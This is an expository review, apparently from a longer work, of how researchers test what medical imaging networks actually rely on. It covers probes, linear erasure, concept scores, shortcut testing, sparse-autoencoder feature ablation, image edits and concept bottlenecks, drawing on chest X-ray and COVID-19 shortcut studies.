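Researchers still commonly infer that a network is biased from the fact that it encodes demographic attributes. A section of *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* is headed "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps" and begins with probes of frozen networks for age, race and sex. Probes can support the claim that the networks encode these attributes, but the claim that this encoding leads to fairness gaps needs other evidence. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* likewise uses a probe to help explain why a chest X-ray network performs unequally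 across groups.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested race and clinical factors in the same way. They used 230,697 chest X-rays from 60,518 patients and six image networks, none trained on those X-rays. They measured how well a probe could predict each of 24 patient characteristics from the representation. Then, for each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the representation that a linear model could predict from it, retrained a classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, and recorded how much the AUC fell.

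Sex was the easiest characteristic to decode from the networks, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. Race had an AUC of 0.83, and removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to decode, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. Removing asthma, depression or smoking history made almost no difference, although the networks encoded all three. A developer who found that a chest X-ray network encoded smoking history might well present this as reassuring, even though these networks barely used it.

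The size of the drop depended much more on how strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding among the patients, which explained about half the variation.

These figures don't establish what any particular hospital's network uses. The classifiers were retrained after each removal, so they could have made up for some of the loss using related features. An average over ten findings could also hide a larger effect on one of them. Kim and colleagues call their measure an association, not proof of a cause. But the two measurements ranked the same characteristics very differently, so how easily a characteristic can be read from a network is a poor guide even to this limited kind of use.

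A performance gap between racial groups doesn't show that information about race causes the gap. In their results, the gap in AUC averaged 0.069, at least 30 times the drop from removing the linear trace of race. A network can therefore perform unequally across groups even when removing that trace barely changes its accuracy.

A probe may be reading something other than the factor it is named after. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart, could predict age and sex accurately at different institutions, but race less accurately and less consistently. The race predictions seemed to come from known differences between the groups in the data. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language. A probe that seems to read a word's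 grammatical category may be detecting the word itself, since many words nearly always belong to one category. In a heart network, a probe for slow filling might be reading the patient's age, because hearts tend to fill more slowly as people get older.

Both sides still need the same missing step, which is evidence that changing the factor's encoding changes the output.

### How language researchers found the same gap

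Researchers who study language networks worked on this problem before researchers who study chest X-rays did. They had an advantage because the content of a sentence is much easier to control than the characteristics of a patient.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied networks that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They wanted to probe for a property that couldn't help with this task, so they trained networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They then probed these networks for tense, using sentences in both the past and the present.

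A network trained only on past-tense sentences doesn't need to distinguish tenses to do its task. But with one network design, the probe still identified tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50 per cent for guessing. Results were similar when the probe tested whether the subject or object of a sentence was singular or plural.

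Glocker and colleagues' network trained only on White patients is effectively a medical version of this experiment. Race didn't vary in its training data, so telling racial groups apart couldn't have reduced its errors, but the probe still predicted race as well as before.

Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors the network started with, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Another program had already learned these vectors from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent. This was still above chance, and it still made little difference whether tense had varied in training. Many medical networks also start from values learned on other data. CheXNet started from weights trained on photographs, so a factor that a probe finds in such a network may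 have been detectable before the network was trained on any X-rays.

An artificial task showed this more clearly. The networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could detect it well above chance. They detected it less well in networks with smaller representations. Perhaps networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

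### Probes that do the work themselves

Even the claim that a network encodes a factor can be too strong if the probe is very powerful. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language network, for parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. They also created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of 45 fixed tags. "Cat" might always have tag 17, for example. The tags are unrelated to any pattern in English, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

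A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the parts of speech right and 71.2 per cent of the random tags. A larger probe, with a middle layer of 1,000 units, got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Because the larger probe did almost as well on random tags, its success on parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo had organised words that way. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the larger probe's middle layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

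Some researchers question whether selectivity is the right standard. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising a probe for memorising, and favours the more accurate probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task's random tags fell substantially when the language network had random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and can't cleanly separate their contributions.

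Voita and Titov proposed measuring how hard it is to recover the correct labels from a representation with a probe. They counted the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representation, including the bits needed to learn the probe. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) gives their figures for one layer. Accuracy was similar, at 97.5 per cent on the real task and 91.9 per cent on the control, but the labels took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

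These controls don't transfer neatly to X-rays. Memorising works for words because the same words reappear in the test. In Glocker and colleagues' study, all of a patient's X-rays were in either the training set or the test set, so a probe gained nothing from memorising a training patient's race. A powerful medical probe could instead do the image analysis itself. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a version of this problem that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder can identify objects from retinal activity, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects. Similarly, the networks in *Reading Race* could predict race from raw pixels.

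A network with random weights is a more practical control for medical probes. Wesp and colleagues used one when they probed CT and MRI networks for anatomy, and the probes did far better on the trained network. This comparison is much stronger evidence that the network encodes anatomy than a single AUC would have been. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, because even a perfectly designed probe measures only what someone can read from the representation, not whether it affects the network's output.

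### What a failed probe can rule out

Defenders of probes can reasonably reply that if nobody can read a factor out of the representation, the output probably doesn't depend on it. Ravichander and colleagues agree that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a good probe couldn't find ejection fraction in a network's representation, a developer could hardly claim that the network detected heart disease from weak pumping.

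The reply works best at the last layer, where the score before the sigmoid is a weighted sum of the representation. A linear probe could have the same weights. So if the score tends to be higher for patients with large hearts, a linear probe with enough data should predict heart size at least as well as the score does.

A linear probe can miss a clinical feature that raises the disease score at both extremes. Suppose one internal number rises whenever the lungs contain either too much air or too little, and the disease score rises with it. A linear probe trained on that number to tell overinflated lungs from underinflated ones would fail, even though the score depends on how much air the lungs contain.

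The reply is weaker for earlier layers, because later layers can combine the numbers in ways that a linear probe can't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in an image and keep a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count from the patches containing objects, but replacing those patches' numbers changed the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the same patches, but replacing their numbers had no effect.

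Kim and colleagues found a similar limit in chest X-ray networks. After they removed all the information about sex and race that a linear model could use from the networks' representations, a small nonlinear network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. A failed linear probe would therefore have been poor evidence that the representations contained no information about sex or race.

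A more practical limit is that medical probes rarely come back negative, so they will seldom rule out factors a network doesn't use, though in principle they can. Probes detected race in all four of Glocker and colleagues' networks, even though radiologists can't see it, and they can be positive even when a network's weights are random. Heart size, which anyone can see on an X-ray, should be even easier to detect.

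A more informative test compares how easily a factor can be read from the network before and after training. If training made no difference, the developer can't claim that the network learned the factor by learning the disease. A large difference better supports that claim, though the output may still not depend on the factor.

The information a network encodes can also matter even if the network doesn't use it. Many hospitals may train their own classifiers on the representation from one general-purpose network, and those classifiers can only use what the representation contains. A probe can show in advance whether that includes a particular finding. It can also reveal a privacy problem, since someone with access to the stored representations could work out things about patients that the images don't visibly show.

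Ivanova and colleagues suggest using probes to plan experiments that test whether a network uses the information it encodes. A probe identifies the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a factor. Researchers can then remove or alter that pattern, run the rest of the network, and check whether its output changes.

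## How can one test what a network's output depends on?

The direct way to test what a network's output depends on is to change something and see whether the output changes. A researcher can alter the numbers inside the trained network, the training that produced it, or the image it receives. But any of these changes may alter more than the factor she meant to test.

### Erasing a factor from the representation

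Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed making a network "forget" a factor. To test a pneumonia network for heart size, a researcher starts with a linear probe. Its weights θ give a direction in which the representation r differs between large and small hearts. She subtracts whatever part of r lies along that direction:

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The probe now gives every patient the same answer, because θ·r′ is always zero. A new probe may still find heart size in other directions, so she trains one, subtracts its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. Then she passes the resulting numbers through the rest of the original network. If the pneumonia score barely changes, the network probably wasn't using heart size at that layer, or at least not in a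 form that a linear probe can find.

In the example of the coloured shapes, an item is blue when x₁ + x₂ is positive. If colour and shape merely share the same two numbers, the probe for shape has weights (1, −1). Erasing shape turns the item (3, 1) into (2, 2), and its colour score stays at 4. If every cross is blue and every circle orange, the probe for shape has weights (1, 1). Erasing shape then turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), and the colour score falls from 4 to 0. Erasure distinguishes these two cases, which a probe's accuracy can't do. But in the second case, erasing shape also erased colour, so the fall doesn't show which of them the network relied on.

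Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a language network that predicts words. With the word itself visible in the input, BERT predicted it correctly 94.1 per cent of the time. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 61.9 per cent. Erasing information about where phrases begin or end did not lower it, although probes could read both the beginnings and the ends from the representation with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Across the six properties studied, a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not indicate how much erasing that property lowered BERT's accuracy. The researchers suggest that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, so a negative result applies only to the layer tested.

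Erasing anything from a network might damage it, so erasure experiments need controls. One is to remove the same number of random directions. If that harms performance as much as erasing the factor does, the experiment provides no evidence that the network used the factor. Another is to give the factor's correct labels back to the network, retrain its later layers and check whether performance recovers. If it doesn't, the erasure removed more than the factor.

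*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them random removal, the control, did more harm than targeted removal. For a detailed set of parts of speech, BERT's accuracy fell to 14.6 per cent after targeted removal and to 4.9 per cent after random removal. Both removed 765 directions from a representation of 768 numbers, which left BERT almost nothing to use.

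A gentler method subtracts one direction for each part of speech. The direction runs from the average representation of all other words to the average for words of that type. Accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent with this method, against 93.9 per cent with random removal. BERT does seem to use this information, but the loss is about 29 points rather than the 80 or so estimated with the older method.

The older method can also remove too little. *LEACE* (2023) reports that probes could still detect parts of speech after 20 rounds of the older method, and *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves mathematically that this method can fail. *LEACE* introduced an erasure method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use. But even perfect linear erasure leaves any information that only a nonlinear model can read, and Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray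 networks contained plenty of it.

It is sensible to try an erasure first on a task that requires the erased factor. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested whether BERT could choose between "goes" and "go", which it can't do reliably without information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If an erasure leaves performance on this task intact, it has not removed the encoding that BERT uses. They found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and for verbs, so erasing one encoding can leave the other in place. A medical researcher could similarly check that erasing heart size ruins a network's ability to detect an enlarged heart before she tries the same erasure on pneumonia detection.

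### When two factors go together

Clinical factors are often correlated, and this can make a network appear to use a factor it ignores. Suppose a representation has just two numbers, x₁ for heart size and x₂ for fluid in the lungs. Both are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The disease output is

h = 3x₁

This network ignores fluid completely. If x₁ stays the same, no change in x₂ can alter the output.

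Now a developer calculates a concept score for fluid. She splits the patients into those with more fluid and those with less, and takes the difference between the two groups' average representations as her concept direction. If the groups differ by d in fluid, they differ by about 0.8d in heart size, because patients with more fluid also tend to have larger hearts. The direction is therefore (0.8, 1), which becomes about (0.62, 0.78) when she scales it to a length of 1. The gradient of the output is (3, 0) for every patient, so the score is

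3 × 0.62 + 0 × 0.78 ≈ 1.87

The score is positive for every patient, so TCAV would give 100 per cent to a factor that has no influence on the output. Heart size, which entirely determines the output, would score only 2.34 by the same method. Comparing the result with random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, since random directions would score positive about as often as negative.

A direction that lies purely along fluid, (0, 1), scores 3 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is correct. The score therefore depends on how the developer found her direction. With plenty of data, a linear classifier would come close to (0, 1) here, because x₂ alone separates the groups. But heavily penalising large weights, a common precaution when data are scarce, pushes the classifier back towards the difference of means. Real networks also rarely represent a factor with a single number of its own. Clough and colleagues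 fitted a linear classifier, so their scores needn't have this fault, but measures of how well a heart pumps and fills are likely to be correlated, and a positive score for one could partly be due to another.

Correlation also complicates erasure. If the developer subtracts only x₂, the output stays the same, but a probe can still predict fluid from heart size. If she keeps erasing until no linear probe can predict fluid, she has to alter heart size (x₁) too, and the output changes although the network never used fluid.

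### Retraining with more or less of a factor

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) intervened during training to test whether chest X-ray networks perform unequally across ages because the networks encode age.

Each of their networks had shared layers followed by two separate final layers, one for the disease and one for age. In ordinary training, errors in predicting age would adjust the shared layers so that they encode age better. The researchers multiplied this adjustment by a number they chose. A large positive number made the shared layers encode age strongly, and a negative one removed information about age from them. They trained five networks with each of 25 multipliers, for a total of 125.

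A linear probe measured how strongly each network encoded age. The probe's average error could range from about 6.4 years, for a network trained to predict age, to 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age every time. For an ordinary network trained only to detect pleural effusion, the probe's error was 11.9 years.

Their measure of unfairness is called separation. Among patients who have effusion, they fitted a logistic curve for how the chance of a positive result changes with age. They fitted another curve for patients without effusion. Each curve has a coefficient for age, β₁ for the first group and β₀ for the second, and separation is the average of their sizes:

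s = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

A value of 0 means that neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate rises or falls steadily with age. The researchers convert s into a change per decade by calculating e¹⁰ˢ, so a separation of 0.01 corresponds to about 10.5 per cent. They call this a change in performance, but it is a change in odds, and the rates themselves change by less.

In the original data, patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without it. Brown and colleagues made a biased training set by dropping some of the older patients without effusion and the younger patients with it, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They also made a balanced set in which the two groups had similar ages. They then compared networks from the two sets that encoded age equally well, with a probe error between 8.5 and 9.5 years:

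| Training data | Networks | Average separation | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 24 | 0.0016 | 1.6% |
| Biased | 43 | 0.0384 | 47% |

The networks trained on biased data were 24 times as unfair as the others, although a probe could read age from both groups of networks about equally well. This is some of the clearest medical evidence that a network can encode a factor without using it. When effusion is equally common at all ages, age is little help in detecting it, and a network can encode age without any effect on its results. The networks trained on biased data also had a slightly higher AUC (0.901 against 0.883), so a developer who looked only at accuracy might have preferred them.

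The test checks whether unfairness changes with how strongly networks trained on the same data encode age. In the biased set, networks that encoded age less strongly were clearly fairer, with a rank correlation of −0.668 between probe error and separation. In the balanced set there was no significant relationship. In the original data the correlation was weak but significant (−0.224), so some shortcut learning was present there too.

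Brown and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly than usual. Unlike a hospital tag, age affects the risk of many diseases, but they still count its effect on a network as a shortcut if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance.

They then examined a network that classifies skin conditions, including acne. People with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the network encoded age strongly, with a probe error of 9.58 years. Its separation was between 0.058 and 0.076, worse than in the biased effusion networks, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. Making the network encode more or less age didn't systematically change its fairness, even though these facts suggest a shortcut. The researchers suggest other causes of the unfairness, such as acne looking different in older people or less accurate labels.

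The acne test found no shortcut, but it did not rule one out. The correlation was −0.177, not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and its p-value was 0.07.

Race gave the opposite result in networks that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Networks from which a probe could read race more accurately tended to be less fair between Black and White patients, with a correlation of 0.469 between probe accuracy and unfairness. Some of the retrained networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate. The acne network plainly encoded age and the cardiomegaly networks plainly encoded race, but changing the encoding reliably changed fairness only for race.

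This method studies a way of training networks, so it can show that a certain dataset and design tend to produce a shortcut, but not how much the network already in the hospital relies on it. Forcing a network to encode more or less information about age may change what else it learns. The researchers also need to know each patient's age or race, have enough patients in every group, and train networks that differ widely in how strongly they encode that attribute, or the correlation means little.

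### Switching off single features

Sparse autoencoders allow a finer intervention, because a researcher can set one feature to zero without directly changing the others. The others can still change as a result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this by dividing the drop in the target feature by the average change in all the others. A high ratio means the intervention was precise, and a ratio near 1 means the other features changed, on average, about as much as the target.

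Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, used single features to reduce mistakes in three models that write reports on chest X-rays. They picked out about 500 features whose activity differed most between the worst reports and the best. They then switched off each one, had the model regenerate reports for 100 patients, and used an automated scorer to count false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. They marked a feature for suppression if errors fell without it, and for strengthening if errors rose.

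An autoencoder never rebuilds a representation perfectly, and its errors could spoil the report. To avoid this, the researchers decoded the features with and without their edits and added only the difference to the model's original representation. When they suppressed or doubled the chosen features, a combined quality score on new patients rose from 31.5 to 33.2 for one model, 33.3 to 35.7 for another and 25.0 to 29.2 for the third.

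The changes in the reports are evidence that the models use something in these features. The evidence for any single feature is weaker, because among 500 candidates tested on 100 patients, some would seem to matter by chance. The gains on new patients show only that the selected features matter as a group. The researchers also chose features by their effect on errors, not by whether they represented a clinical factor, so the experiment can't show that a model writes "enlarged heart" because of the heart's size. Features that helped tended to be similar across the three models, but those linked to false findings were specific to each, so finding a fault in one model may be of little help in predicting faults in another.

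Single features can also show that an answer depends on something with no medical meaning. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, studied MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. The model sometimes changed its answer when they reworded a question without changing its meaning. They found a feature that responded to formal language. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", and the model was more likely to answer yes when the feature's activity was low.

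The researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording had reversed the answer. In each, they removed the change in this one feature and left everything else alone. On average this undid 45 per cent of the shift between yes and no, and in 23 cases the original answer came back. In a larger test, switching the feature off for every question reduced the reversal rate from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Switching off random features had no effect. So this feature influences the model's answers, but it can't be the only cause of the reversals, since most of them remained.

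A feature that seems to have no effect is harder to interpret, because the network may have another feature that does the same thing. Among the best-described features in MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues found two for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Switching off one might change nothing if the other can replace it. The test itself can also be flawed. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one experiment pushed a feature in the wrong direction because of an assumption about its sign, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

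Pushing a feature too hard has the opposite problem, because a strange report may only show that the model is in a state that no real X-ray would produce. Bouzid and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 100 and settled on 10, which visibly changed the reports but kept the model's internal state close to normal.

### Changing the image

Editing the input tests what an output depends on without requiring anyone to know where the network represents a factor, and a doctor can judge the edited image for herself. The simplest edit is to remove the image. When Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced chest X-rays with a plain grey picture, a larger version of MedGemma gave the same answer as before 85 per cent of the time. When they substituted another patient's X-ray, only 19.6 per cent of its answers changed. An unchanged answer isn't always a failure, since "no" may be correct for both patients. But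 of the three models they tested this way, the larger MedGemma was also the most consistent when they reworded questions, and some of that consistency may have come from relying little on the X-ray.

More ambitious edits change one thing in the picture. *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) describes an image generator that takes two lists of numbers, one for the patient's anatomy and one for the signs of disease that the classifier responds to. For a real X-ray with signs of COVID-19, the software searches for the two lists that best reproduce both the picture and the classifier's output. Setting the second list to zero produces a version of the same chest that the classifier labels healthy, and the difference between the two pictures shows what had to change.

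The classifier guided the generator's training, so the changes should reflect what the classifier responds to. But this also made the generated X-rays unusually easy for the classifier. It classified 93.7 per cent of them as intended, but only 75 per cent of real ones correctly. Dravid and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that the generator has captured the features the classifier associates with the disease. The figure also suggests that the generated X-rays lack much of what makes real ones hard to classify, so they may not explain the classifier's mistakes.

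An edited image may also look unlike any real patient's. Dravid and colleagues give the example of gradually turning a handwritten 0 into a 1, which produces intermediate shapes that are neither digit. A classifier still scores such an image, but the score may depend more on the image's strangeness than on the factor under test. Even covering part of an X-ray requires choosing what to put there. Dravid and colleagues used the image's average brightness because a black or white patch might itself push the classifier towards one answer.

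Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, moved a small window across real slides of bowel tissue to avoid using artificial images. They wanted to test an explanation as a scientific claim by trying to prove it wrong. They studied a published network that estimates risk in bowel cancer. From its developers' analyses, they put together a verbal explanation that aggressive tumour and tumour spreading into fat should raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells should lower it.

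They looked for places where sliding the window slightly would bring in one of these features. The score rose when the window took in healthy glands or immune cells, although the explanation predicted that both would lower it. Only the claim about fat passed this test, and it did so consistently. The researchers noticed that immune cells went with low scores in many other places, so the claim about immune cells may be true in some surroundings and false in others.

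These examples show that the explanation doesn't hold everywhere, but they can't show how often it fails, because the researchers chose the locations. Moving the window to include a new feature also removes some tissue from the opposite side, so the feature isn't the only change.

In a comparison of whole explanations, GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, described 132 patches of tissue and then used an explanation to predict whether the network would score each one high or low. Predictions based on the detailed explanation had an AUC of 0.62. A one-line explanation, that tumour raises the score and immune cells lower it, worked equally well. An irrelevant explanation about cows and camels gave an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. GPT-4o's mistakes may have hidden some of the difference between the explanations, but there was no sign that the extra detail in the longer one improved predictions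 of the network's output.

### Forcing the output through named factors

A concept bottleneck model is designed to fix in advance what its output depends on. A first model predicts named clinical factors from the image, and a second model produces the diagnosis from those predictions alone. The explanation is therefore part of how the diagnosis is produced, rather than post hoc. A doctor who sees that a predicted factor is wrong can correct it and run the second model again.

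Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, built one from 2,374 X-rays, half with a lung lesion and half with no abnormality. A radiologist picked 28 concepts from written reports. The first model recognised them poorly, and its top-scoring concept captured only 27.3 per cent of those in the reports. Yet it diagnosed nearly as well as an ordinary network, with an F1 score of 0.76 against 0.78. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. When the radiologist merged the concepts into six groups, the top-scoring group captured 97.1 per cent and the F1 score rose to 0.94.

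These figures are impressive, but a bottleneck is informative only if its factors are separate from the answer. One of the six groups is "Unremarkable", which means a healthy scan. Every patient in the study had either a lesion or a healthy scan, so that concept is almost the same as the diagnosis. The original 28 concepts also included "Lung cancer".

Other information can leak through the factors. Suppose the first model scores "mass" at 0.9 when there is a mass and a hospital tag, and at 0.8 when there is a mass but no tag. A doctor would read both scores as "mass present". The second model can detect the tag by splitting the scores at 0.85, even though the tag isn't on the list.

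*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a precise definition of this kind of leakage. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it, and Y the diagnosis. The score leaks information about the diagnosis if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, the score reveals more about the diagnosis than the concept itself does. A score for one concept can also carry information about another, and some designs include a side route that lets information bypass the concepts altogether.

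Rounding every score to yes or no would remove the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, but it would also discard the model's uncertainty about whether there is a mass. When developers train the two models together, a hidden code can develop in the first model's scores. Rafferty and colleagues instead trained their second model on yes-or-no concepts taken from the reports, so it couldn't have learned such a code. They didn't test for leakage, though, and their design still allows it in another way. The first model might base its "mass" score partly on the kind of scanner used, and the score passed to the second model wouldn't show this.

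### Using the right factor and a shortcut as well

Suppose a researcher overcomes all these difficulties and proves that a pneumonia network uses lung opacity. The network may still use a hospital tag too. Let opacity and tag each be 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the score before the sigmoid be

2 × opacity + 3 × tag − 2.5

Removing opacity always lowers this sum by 2, whether the researcher removes it inside the network or in the image. She would rightly conclude that opacity raises the network's score, as a doctor would expect. But with a threshold of 0.5, the network flags a patient with clear lungs and a tag, who scores 0.62, and misses a patient with an opacity and no tag, who scores 0.38.

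To find the tag's effect, somebody has to suspect it and test it. Researchers can instead remove every factor except those that doctors approve of and see whether the network still works. Nakka's test on a mammogram network came close to this, though some of the features he kept responded to the background. Even this test can mislead if the shortcut and the disease nearly always occur together in the test data. If almost every patient with an opacity also has a tag, and almost nobody else does, removing the tag's contribution will hardly change the AUC. The test data must include patients with only one of the two, such as people with pneumonia whose X-rays have no tag.

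## Can explanations reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing?

Developers hope explanations will lead people to suspect shortcuts they hadn't thought to test for. For example, a heat map might highlight the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist might notice the hospital tag there, and the hospital might then reject the model. Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the heat maps weren't what alerted people to the problem.

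### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined how such networks work. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where they worked, they were suspicious because the training X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from a different source than those of patients without it. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the marker that labels the patient's left or right side, would predict the disease perfectly.

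The researchers built a dataset of the same kind, with 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and 112,120 X-rays of patients without it from a single American hospital. They trained a network with the same design as CheXNet, and it did well on new X-rays from the same sources. On X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain, it lost half its predictive performance. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first dataset. The researchers hadn't expected this, because the Spanish X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

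The researchers also tested other possible explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Many of the Spanish diagnoses came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had no visible signs of the disease on an X-ray. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

The researchers turned to explanations only after that. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained an image generator to redraw COVID-negative X-rays as COVID-positive ones, and the reverse. The generator changed how opaque the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. It had learned from the X-rays, not the classifiers, so its changes show how the sources differed.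 The classifiers reliably assigned the redrawn X-rays to the new class, which suggests that they relied on many of the same differences.

The best evidence came from changing the X-rays by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient rose about a millionfold. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random, same-sized patches had a larger effect. Moving another healthy patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

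The researchers already suspected from their knowledge of the data that the sources differed, and the drop in performance at other hospitals showed that something was wrong. The explanations helped them work out what it was. For example, the maps drew their attention to the position of the shoulders, and they could then test whether it mattered.

A doctor usually sees only the current patient's map, and one map probably would not have been enough to reveal the problem. Janizek told the Allen School that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many.

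DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations should be a condition of clinical use, because a model that relies on a shortcut can still do well when tested at a new hospital. They found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) about as well at new hospitals as at the ones they were trained on. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network that used sex as a shortcut would keep its accuracy. The warning is fair, but they trained separate networks to detect these factors, so the result shows only that the COVID-19 networks could have used them as shortcuts.

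### Planted faults

The COVID-19 researchers were looking for problems. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone who wasn't. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, sort knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and recognise dog breeds.

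The researchers created a faulty bone-age network by pasting a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every training X-ray in the pre-puberty class. They trained other faulty networks with a different shortcut, either vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then added the shortcut to clean X-rays that a network had placed in another class. They called the network faulty if this switched more than 85 per cent of its answers to the shortcut's class, and sound if none of the shortcuts switched more than 10 per cent. They therefore knew which networks relied on a shortcut before they looked at any explanation.

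They tested four kinds of saliency map, concept scores from TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on an output. For the saliency maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The table gives their scores for the bone-age networks. The gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the layers. The ideal map highlights only the shortcut.

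| Maps compared | Tag, gradient | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, gradient | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault: faulty network on X-rays with the shortcut, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown fault: faulty against sound network, clean X-rays | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: faulty against sound network, X-rays with the shortcut | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
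| False alarm: sound network on X-rays with the shortcut, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | not given | not given |

When the tag was on the X-ray and the network relied on it, the maps usually highlighted the tag. Results for the stripes were similar. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. With the gradient method, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted would have a reason to investigate, but not much evidence that the network used it.

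The maps did not reveal the blur, even on blurred X-rays. The figures are in some doubt, because another table in the paper's appendix gives a similarity of 0.70 for what seems to be the same measurement. But the concept scores did not reveal the blur either. Blur would be hard to spot on a map, because a warm patch over the background doesn't show that the background's sharpness is what matters there.

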